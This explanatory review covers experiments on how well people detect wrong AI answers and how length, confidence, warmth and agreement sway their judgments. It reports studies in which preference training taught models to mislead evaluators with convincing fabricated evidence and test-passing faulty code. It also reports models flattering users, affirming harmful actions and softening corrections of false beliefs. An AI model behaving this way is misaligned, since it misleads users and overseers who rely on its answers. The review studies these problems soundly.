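In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions, each paired with an answer, without knowing who had written the answers. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors'. In another experiment, 98 people tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. The good ratings therefore probably don't come from a preference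 for AI itself.

The 87% overstates how many outright errors people accepted, because the low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate. Participants also only imagined being the patient, and a real patient might know more about the condition or read more carefully. Still, acceptance rates for more and less accurate AI answers differed by only eight percentage points.

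### Programmers who could run the code

People have a better chance of spotting wrong answers about programming, because they can run the code. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) found errors in 52% of the answers that the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, gave to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In the paper's experiment, 12 programmers, 11 of them students, had 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones on up to eight questions. They could run the code, search the web and read documentation, but couldn't look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

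All 12 participants tested some of the code, yet 39% of the time they failed to notice that a ChatGPT answer was wrong. Seven said afterwards that the clear and comprehensive explanations had made the answers seem right. Six blamed their lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it. With so few people and questions, the researchers could easily have missed such a link, and the 39% figure is imprecise.

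Evidence on expertise is mixed. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to judge whether news texts were genuine or fake, and whether a person or a machine had written them. Those who reported more expertise tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35. But judging a news text is different from checking an answer, and in the chatbot experiments people's sense of their own knowledge was a poor guide to how well they judged answers.

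### Whether preference training hides errors

Preference training might teach models to make errors that people don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference training. It compared each of two small models before and after RLHF, one on questions about long passages and the other on programming problems.

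For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes and access to the passage to decide which of two options was correct. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code on tests they wrote. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once on judgements of this task and once on general votes from Chatbot Arena. They measured false acceptance only on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

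| Task and training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgements of the task | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, trained on Arena votes | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

After training, the models were hardly any more accurate, but evaluators approved of their answers more often. Before training, the reading model's answers sometimes switched from supporting one option to supporting the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model's faulty programs used to fail the evaluator's first test, but after training some of them passed every test the evaluator wrote and failed only on harder cases.

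A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the cause. They examined the code and found that the training had cut the reading passages so short that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The automatic judge that scored the model's answers was not given the passage. Under these conditions, the model could only learn to make its answers sound right.

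Chandna and colleagues then reran the version trained on Arena votes, this time using full passages and a newer model, which they let reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the automatic judge's scores no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though the misleading pattern didn't return. The original result therefore seems to depend on several details of the setup. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment, where shortening had affected about a third of the problems.

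The human results still show that people can accept far more errors from one model than from another, even when the first is no more accurate. But they are weak evidence that ordinary preference training produces this difference when there is enough information to reward right answers.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found something similar in models that other researchers had trained. They used three AI models as judges and looked at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that the judges had accepted as correct when shown only the answer. When shown the model's explanation, the judges caught 72% of these errors from one model before its preference training and 60% after it. Because the judges were AI models, this is indirect evidence about people.

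### Experiments from 2026

Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 19 undergraduates who had passed a test in mathematics and reading. The students judged answers to 40 competition problems, half of them wrong. They judged correctly about 84% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 81% when they also saw the model's explanation. With about 150 judgements of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the explanations didn't help much, probably because these students could solve the problems themselves.

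Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested 24 professionals from fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare. Each judged 15 answers that GPT-5 had generated in August 2025 to questions from a standard critical thinking test. In seven of the answers, the researchers had reversed the conclusion but left the reasoning unchanged, so an answer might argue that an assumption was unnecessary and then conclude that it was necessary. Everything participants needed to catch the error was on the screen.

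Participants caught between about 25% and 54% of the wrong answers, depending on the length of the answer. When answers were short, they accepted about 72% of the right ones and 76% of the wrong ones, so their judgments did not help distinguish between the two. They did much better with medium-length answers, accepting 81% of the right ones and 46% of the wrong ones. Only seven answers were wrong, so the differences between lengths may partly reflect which questions happened to fall into each group.

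This result is surprising because the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment often noticed when an argument contradicted itself. But they had money at stake on each verdict, and some of the contradictions they saw ran through the whole argument. A single reversed line at the end of a sound argument may be easier to miss, especially for a reader who has already agreed with the reasoning.

### Which kinds of error people catch

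The experiments differ too much for an exact ranking, but they show a rough pattern.

| Task | What people could use | How they did |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Zhu and colleagues) | Their own working | 81 to 84% of verdicts correct |
| Programs, before preference training (Wen and colleagues) | Tests they wrote and ran | Accepted 30% of wrong programs |
| Programming questions (*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*) | Running code, web search | Missed 39% of wrong answers |
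| Long passages, before preference training (Wen and colleagues) | The passage, for three minutes | Accepted 41 to 47% of wrong answers |
| Critical thinking (Friedman and colleagues) | The reasoning on the screen | Accepted 46 to 75% of wrong answers |
| Exams and trivia (Steyvers and colleagues) | Their own knowledge | Discrimination of 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5 |
| Medical answers (Shekar and colleagues) | Their own knowledge | Accepted 87% of low-accuracy answers |

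People are best at spotting wrong answers when they can work out the answer without the model, by solving the problem themselves or running the program. This advantage depends on how thorough the check is. Someone who has seen a faulty program pass three simple tests may be more confident in it than someone who never ran it.

Users do worst on specialised facts that they can neither work out nor test. Tax advice, such as the answer about deducting part of the rent, is like the medical answers in this respect. Familiar facts are presumably easier to judge when the user already knows the answer. The trivia questions are a poor test of this, because many were so obscure that the model's own confidence was low. People were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones on these questions than on the exam questions.

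In most of these experiments, a large share of the answers were wrong. Current assistants make far fewer errors on questions of this kind, and people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, so the experiments could overstate how well people spot wrong answers in everyday use. They could also understate it, because someone whose money or health is at stake has more reason to check an answer and can spend more than three minutes on it.

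### From judging answers to comparing models

Nearly all of these experiments tested people on single answers, and poor results there don't necessarily mean that people rank models wrongly. If people's confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, discrimination of 0.59 corresponds to labelling about 56% of answers correctly. If the mistakes are random and fall equally on both models, a five-point difference in accuracy will look like a difference of about 0.6 points. Detecting that difference at the 5% level with 80% power would take about 95,000 questions per model, which a large crowd could ask but no single user will.

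The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how biased evaluators can be towards one model. Preference training left the programming model about as accurate as before, but the share of its programs that evaluators approved rose by 14 percentage points. People who compared the two versions by how many programs looked correct would have wrongly concluded that the trained one was much more accurate.

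Errors that are harder to spot can also help people rank models correctly. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models and found that the more accurate models' errors tended to be harder for their AI judges to catch. One likely reason is that a strong model's remaining errors come from difficult questions. Suppose one model is 90% accurate and another is 85% accurate. If people accept 95% of right answers from both, but 60% of the first model's errors and only 20% of the second's, the models will seem right 91.5% and 83.75% of the time. People would pick the better model, and more easily than if they caught every error, but they would miss most of its mistakes.

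The programmers in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* compared human answers with ChatGPT's and did fairly well overall. They rated the human answers as more correct, with an average of 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for ChatGPT's, and preferred them 65% of the time. So people who miss many individual errors can still notice that one source is better when the difference is large. But the programmers also recognised which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so some of the difference may reflect what they already thought of ChatGPT.

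The Oxford experiment also suggests that the most accurate model on a test may not be the most accurate in conversation. When given the full scenario, Llama 3 was best at naming relevant conditions, at 99.2%, and Command R+ was worst, at 90.8%. In conversations with users, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition slightly more often than Llama 3 or GPT-4o, though the difference was within the margin of error. Yet its users then listed the fewest relevant conditions on average, and GPT-4o's users listed the most.

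## Experiments on length, confidence and tone

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, most programmers who missed errors in ChatGPT's answers blamed its clear and comprehensive explanations. People can be wrong about why they made a mistake, so researchers have also tested the effect of presentation directly. They change how an answer is presented and either keep its accuracy the same or measure it separately.

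### Statements that are easy to read

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy something feels to take in. Both good writing and a readable colour make text feel easy. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, but the students judged slightly more statements true when the words were red or blue than when they were green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read on white.

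*On Judgments of Truth & Beauty* (Schwarz) explains the effect through familiarity. People tend to believe what they have heard before, because a claim that many others accept often has some truth to it, and they can mistake ease of reading for familiarity. Rhyme also seems to make claims more believable. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment in which people found "birds of a feather flock together" more believable than a version ending in "conjointly".

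Reber and Unkelbach argue that this habit is justified. Hearing a statement repeatedly makes it easier to process, so if most statements people hear are true, most that feel easy to process are true too. In their example, 90% of familiar statements are true, and people call 60% of them true without knowing which ones are true. They are right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), which is better than guessing.

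But another premise of the argument is that repetition makes false statements just as easy to process as true ones. If so, people can't use ease of processing to tell which of two familiar statements is false. Similarly, users can't use it to tell which of two well-written answers is more accurate.

People can unlearn the habit of believing statements because they are easy to read. In an experiment by Unkelbach, participants first saw statements they knew to be true or false, and all the false ones were in easy-to-read colours. Afterwards, they were more likely to believe new statements that were hard to read. They could learn this only because they knew which of the first statements were false.

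### Advisers who sound sure

People also tend to believe advisers who sound sure of themselves, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when such an adviser is wrong. They asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with help from a fictional adviser whose confidence averaged either 95% or 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one.

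Participants found accurate advisers more credible when they were confident, but gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) similarly found that an error damaged a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's.

In a second experiment by Sah and colleagues, participants either couldn't find out how accurate the adviser was or had to pay for that information. In both cases, confident advisers had more influence, whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying performance data on advisers who sounded more confident.

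People therefore punish misplaced confidence only after they see the mistake. Users of AI assistants are usually in a situation closer to that of the participants in the second experiment, especially when they ask for something like tax advice. If the result applies to them, a confident wrong answer is more persuasive and less likely to be checked.

### Assertive and cautious answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of confident wording in language models' answers. They had five models write how-to guides, news summaries and product descriptions, and used hidden instructions to make some answers assertive and others cautious. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

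| Style of answer | Share with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If these were three different models, the crowdworkers would have ranked them in reverse order of accuracy. The cautious answers probably had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

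The researchers' own figures are imprecise because they checked only about 60 answers in each of the five styles. The gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is therefore only two or three answers. They also knew what they were testing. Even so, crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, and the researchers' check found no evidence that the assertive answers were more accurate.

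Complex language didn't have the same effect. Crowdworkers found errors about equally often in answers full of technical terms and in answers written as if for a child (4.4% and 5.1%). The researchers found errors somewhat less often in the technical answers (18.6% against 25.0%), so technical language was, if anything, a sign of accuracy.

A bad overall impression also affected how people judged the facts. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers a question with the answer to a different one, the workers correctly marked the answer as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual.

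### Length and grammar compared with truth

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) studied how much factual errors matter to people compared with other faults. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and edited them where necessary. Some versions were short, some had spelling or grammar mistakes, and some had factual errors. Some of the factual errors were glaring, such as the advice in one answer about stress to drink ten cups of coffee a day and practise "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

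Wu and Aji had 377 crowdworkers choose between pairs of answers. A second group of 20 people, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of the same pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A version with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

| Version of the answer | Rating from crowdworkers | Rating from the second group |
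|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

Among crowdworkers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding major factual errors lowered it by only 66. Their ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time. The second group also disliked short answers but cared much more about errors, and its ratings imply that the short correct answer would win 69% of the time.

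Crowdworkers put long false answers above short true ones because they shared a preference for length. They may also have been inattentive, which would push the ratings together but would not explain that order. Their ratings all fell fairly close to the starting value of 1000, and their choices agreed only slightly with the second group's. When Wu and Aji asked them about accuracy alone, they still rated short correct answers (963) and short answers with major errors (955) as nearly equal.

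### Models that copied ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, many developers were training small, freely available models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained several such imitations. About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

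On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31. The largest of the small models fell from 20 to 15 after training on ChatGPT's answers. It did learn ChatGPT's style. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's, and it came to use lists in most of the places where ChatGPT did.

The crowdworkers rated answers to different questions from those in the factual test, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors they missed. Someone who asks for a birthday poem may not care that the model knows fewer facts. The crowdworkers also noticed some differences in ability, since they gave higher ratings to imitations built on larger models. But a company choosing between the small model's two versions by popularity would have picked the one that knew less. Gudibande and colleagues did improve the small model's knowledge by training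 it on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test, which raised its score to 27.

These three experiments are from 2023 and used models that made far more mistakes than current ones do. Newer work on length is less one-sided. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging accuracy. Friedman and colleagues, however, found that people missed more errors in short GPT-5 answers than in medium-length ones.

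### A warm chatbot and a search button

People in everyday life can also look things up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 appeared beside each question, with its answer already given. For each participant, the chatbot was right on three randomly chosen questions and wrong on the other three.

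About half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The rest had a warm one, which gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to keep chatting. Everyone had a web search button and could use any other source, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Those who trusted chatbots less checked more, but the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had just caught one making mistakes. Participants didn't check wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones, and the chatbot's warmth made no clear difference.

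Participants had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their odds of agreeing with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right. But those who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, partly because the researchers picked wrong answers that were common in search results. For instance, Asian elephants are a popular wrong answer to the mirror question (the right one is bottlenose dolphins). Searching should help more when only the chatbot makes the mistake.

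People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but they weren't more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so the tools may not have been the reason.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases reliance on a chatbot when it is wrong. However, the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). When they analysed all the answers together, the effect was smaller and also not significant (p = 0.077). The results are therefore at least as consistent with warmth increasing agreement in general as with a specific effect on agreement with wrong answers, and they could also be due to chance. Warmth didn't significantly reduce participants' accuracy.

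The experiment may have understated the effect of warmth, because participants already rated the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one. If warmth does make people more likely to agree with a chatbot, a warm model will seem more accurate than a neutral one that gives the same answers. The experiment changed only the wording, so it didn't test whether training a model to be warm also makes it less accurate.

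### When presentation is a useful sign

Users often have good reason to pay attention to length and confidence. A longer answer may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and even the more careful raters in Wu and Aji's experiment preferred longer correct answers. Confidence is informative if a speaker sounds sure more often when right than when wrong. Suppose an accountant is right 85% of the time, and sounds sure when giving 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. A client can then be about 92% sure that a confident answer is right, but only about 65% sure that a hesitant one is.

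If a model instead sounds sure 98% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and is right 85% of the time, a confident answer from it is still only 85% likely to be right. The client learns nothing about the answer's accuracy from the model's tone, but may respond to it as they would to the accountant's.

Length can mislead in a similar way. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of being true, an answer with five claims is entirely correct about 90% of the time, and one with twenty about 67% of the time. The longer answer may still be more useful, but a model can also add claims without being more accurate. For example, the "yes" answer about the spare room looks more complete because it explains the calculation, but the explanation is useful only if the employee can claim the deduction.

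Length, confidence and tone are probably least reliable for comparing models. A hesitant answer from a single model can be a useful warning if the wording reflects the model's internal confidence, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when it did. But a difference in tone between two models may only reflect how their companies trained them.

Preference training can make the problem worse by rewarding a confident tone. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, answers that people found more assertive got higher overall ratings (a correlation of 0.68), while factual errors lowered ratings much less than refusals did. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. The models differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence that RLHF made Llama 2 more assertive.

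## Experiments on agreement and flattery

An assistant can also win approval by agreeing with the user. Its tone can change without changing its claims, but agreeing with a mistaken user usually means saying something false.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how readily 11 models approve of what users say they have done or plan to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. In one Reddit post, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. Readers replied that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention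 to clean up "commendable".

The paper's best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which appears to mean a difference in percentage points. On the general requests for advice, human advisers affirmed the user 39% of the time. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that rate, and The Decoder gives the range as 38 to 55 percentage points. The average difference of 48 points puts the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* instead treats the 49% as a ratio, saying a model is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view. That would put the models at about 58% on these requests.

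The 49% seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, one figure for each set of messages. Only the 48 is a difference from a measured human rate. The 51 is the percentage of Reddit posts on which the models sided with the writer, and the human rate there is zero because the researchers chose only posts that readers had condemned. The 47 is the percentage of the time that models affirmed the harmful actions.

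Even the comparison of 87% with 39% leaves out many answers, because Cheng and colleagues counted only those that clearly approved or clearly disapproved, about 885 of the 3,027 for a typical model. In an appendix to their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also calculated explicit approval as a share of all answers. By that measure, two of the 11 models approved less often than the human advisers. Those advisers were professional advice columnists and Reddit users whose comments were popular, and they may be blunter than most people's friends.

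The Reddit figure is weaker evidence of sycophancy because the models had to choose between two verdicts, and choosing at random would have cleared the writer half the time. When the models could answer freely, they approved in 56% of cases.

### Which replies people preferred

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit readers had blamed the writer in these disputes, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

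The table shows the estimated effect of getting the agreeable version. Trust was scored from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
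| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The replies affected people's view of the conflict less when it was their own. They probably already had a settled opinion of it and knew details that a reader of a short story would not. About 75% of participants who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who got agreeable ones.

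The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, but whether they were warm and chatty or neutral made no significant difference to how far people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. In the second experiment, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply. They rated it higher and trusted it more than those who were told it came from an AI. But it didn't change their view of the dispute any more, so labeling a reply as AI-written did not reduce its influence.

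Advice about a conflict can't be checked against a correct answer. Reddit readers' verdicts reflect the norms of one community, and nobody had judged the real conflicts in the live chats. These experiments therefore show that people prefer advisers who agree with them, but give only indirect evidence that people mistake agreement for accuracy. The closest measure to perceived accuracy is trust in the adviser's ability, for which participants rated how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous it was. People who had been told they were right gave higher ratings on this too, though by less than half a point in the live chat.

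The critical chatbot in the live chat was a poor stand-in for an honest one because it treated the user's behaviour as wrong whatever the user described. Some participants who disliked its advice may well have had good reason. The researchers left out a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

### Comparison with an ordinary chatbot

Hall and Hart's experiment, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, did include an ordinary chatbot. According to Lee's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people each chose a relationship problem that was bothering them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

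People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer messages, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. The default chatbot scored close to the validating one on attraction, enjoyment and engagement.

This makes it less likely that Cheng and colleagues' results depend only on an unusually harsh alternative, although Hall and Hart's challenging chatbot was also designed to take a side. Participants reported their own learning, and people may feel they have learned more from a conversation just because it was harder work. If those reports were accurate, participants preferred to return to the chatbot that had taught them less.

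### Whether people notice the bias

Users could correct for an assistant's flattery if they recognised it. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested whether people recognise it on political issues, where they are used to looking out for bias. Participants talked to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to agree with their position or to argue against it. They rated the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased, although both took a side.

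PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes the later experiments, which had 1,019 and 1,183 participants. In the last one, the researchers separated the effects of facts and validation by having some versions of the chatbot offer facts about the issue and others only validate or disagree. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A user who has learned to distrust compliments may therefore still miss a misleading choice of facts.

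Users can turn against chatbots that disagree with them, even when they haven't asked for a debate. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports University of Michigan research that found this reaction to disagreement on social issues.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in what people wrote after the live chat. Without being prompted, about 7% of those who had talked to the agreeable version described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical version. This is a crude measure because few people mentioned the subject, but the responses don't show that people noticed the agreeable version's bias. In the second experiment, the agreeable reply had more influence on people who thought their adviser was objective.

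### When agreement costs accuracy

Experiments on problems with right answers can show whether a chatbot's agreement leads people to make more mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, 24 novices looked for faults in machine-learning models with the help of two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. With the more sycophantic one, participants were less likely to correct their misconceptions and spent longer following unhelpful advice. Most didn't notice that it was excessively agreeable. The sample is small, but the result bears directly on accuracy, because the faults were real and the users' theories about them were wrong.

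An assistant can also correct a user's mistake too gently. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, in five languages on false statements made from the wrong options in a multiple-choice exam. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers. Both took the statement for granted, as people often do when they ask an assistant for help with something else.

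The models objected to the false statement in about 65% of their answers to these requests. In 29% of all the answers, they mixed an objection with praise or confirmation, usually putting the approval first. Many objections were also indirect, such as describing a false claim as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". The average answer was about 47 lines long, and the objection took up two or three of them.

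The researchers then recruited 300 speakers of English, German and Chinese to test how such answers affected readers' judgments. Participants rated the accuracy of five false statements on a five-point scale before and after reading a model's answer to the student. Each participant saw one kind of answer: a plain refutation, a softened objection, approval followed by a softened objection, or approval alone.

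Among English and German speakers, only plain refutations reliably lowered the ratings of the false statements. Even then, English speakers rated the statements as inaccurate only 47% of the time and German speakers 44%. After a softened objection, both groups did so about 29% of the time.

The pattern differed among Chinese speakers, whose ratings fell significantly only for answers that approved first and then objected gently. This could reflect different expectations about politeness, but the Chinese participants also had more education, and if the groups were equal in size, only about 25 people per language read each kind of answer. The English and German results are more convincing together than either would be alone because they are similar.

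A researcher with an answer key could give a model full credit for a correction that most readers missed. Two models might object to the same false statements, yet leave their users with very different beliefs. Users of the model that objected more gently would also have less reason to think it had disagreed with them. Plainer wording and prompting the model to be more sceptical can both help. When the researchers made answers begin with "Wait a minute", models objected to false statements more often, although some also objected to more true ones.

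### How agreement gets into the training data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed how users' liking for agreement could influence models. They analysed about 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. They used a language model to label how the answers in each pair differed, then calculated which differences best predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's stated views was among the strongest predictors.

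Truthful answers were also more likely to win, so the data rewarded both truthfulness and agreement with the user. These conflict when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed a misconception over a correct one, and so did the models that companies train to predict people's preferences. Optimising answers to score highly with one such model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Preference training therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic overall, though it did in the GPT-4o update.

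Companies may also make a model more agreeable without meaning to. Yazan and colleagues changed only their warm chatbot's wording, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to be warmer and tested their accuracy. They report in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* that this training raised error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as factual questions and medical advice. The warm models were also more likely to confirm a user's false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad.

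The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, which rarely include unhappy users who hold mistaken beliefs. A company that relied on those scores could conclude that warmth had not made the models less accurate.

A model can also become more agreeable as someone uses it. Penn State reports that its researchers and colleagues at MIT found that long conversations can lead a chatbot to mirror the user's views and become somewhat less accurate, because it stores details about the user. Someone who compares two assistants in a few short conversations would not see this.

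### When flattery backfires

Agreeing with users doesn't always make them trust a chatbot more. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 people talked to a chatbot that was either friendly or reserved, and that either moved towards the user's opinion or kept its own. Agreement increased trust in the reserved chatbot, which seemed more genuine when it changed its view, but lowered trust in the friendly one, where agreement on top of compliments looked insincere.

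In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), one group answered factual questions with help from standard ChatGPT and another with help from a version built to agree with whatever they said. After an initial round, participants could choose whether to keep using their chatbot. Those with the sycophantic version said they trusted it less, and they also relied on it less. However, participants could check the facts, and a chatbot that agrees with everything is easier to notice than one that leans slightly towards the user.

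The largest body of contrary evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,510 Americans each did ten tasks drawn from a set of 30. The set included dividing money with a stranger, investing in a fund and estimating a tax bill from simplified tables. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made their final decision straight away, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a few minutes with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

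The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. If people took this advice at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have moved further apart. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% predicted that they would.

Without a chat, the average final choices of people with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic one reduced it by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

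Two groups can converge on a bad decision, so moving closer together doesn't show that they became more accurate. But on tasks with a right answer, people who had used the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who had used none. An assistant that favours the user's side can still supply a missing fact or a correct calculation. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users also learn to expect some slant and discount it. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less, although frequent users may differ in other ways.

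The more sycophantic version gave the right answer less often on these tasks, and people liked it slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. The participants didn't know how the chatbots differed, so they weren't simply objecting to the idea of a chatbot that flatters.

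These findings are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' because the two teams compared different things. People preferred approval to criticism in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and slightly preferred a fair amount of approval to even more in Conlon and Schwardmann's. Users may like about as much agreement as current assistants offer. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models, every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and the average imbalance had not grown since 2024.

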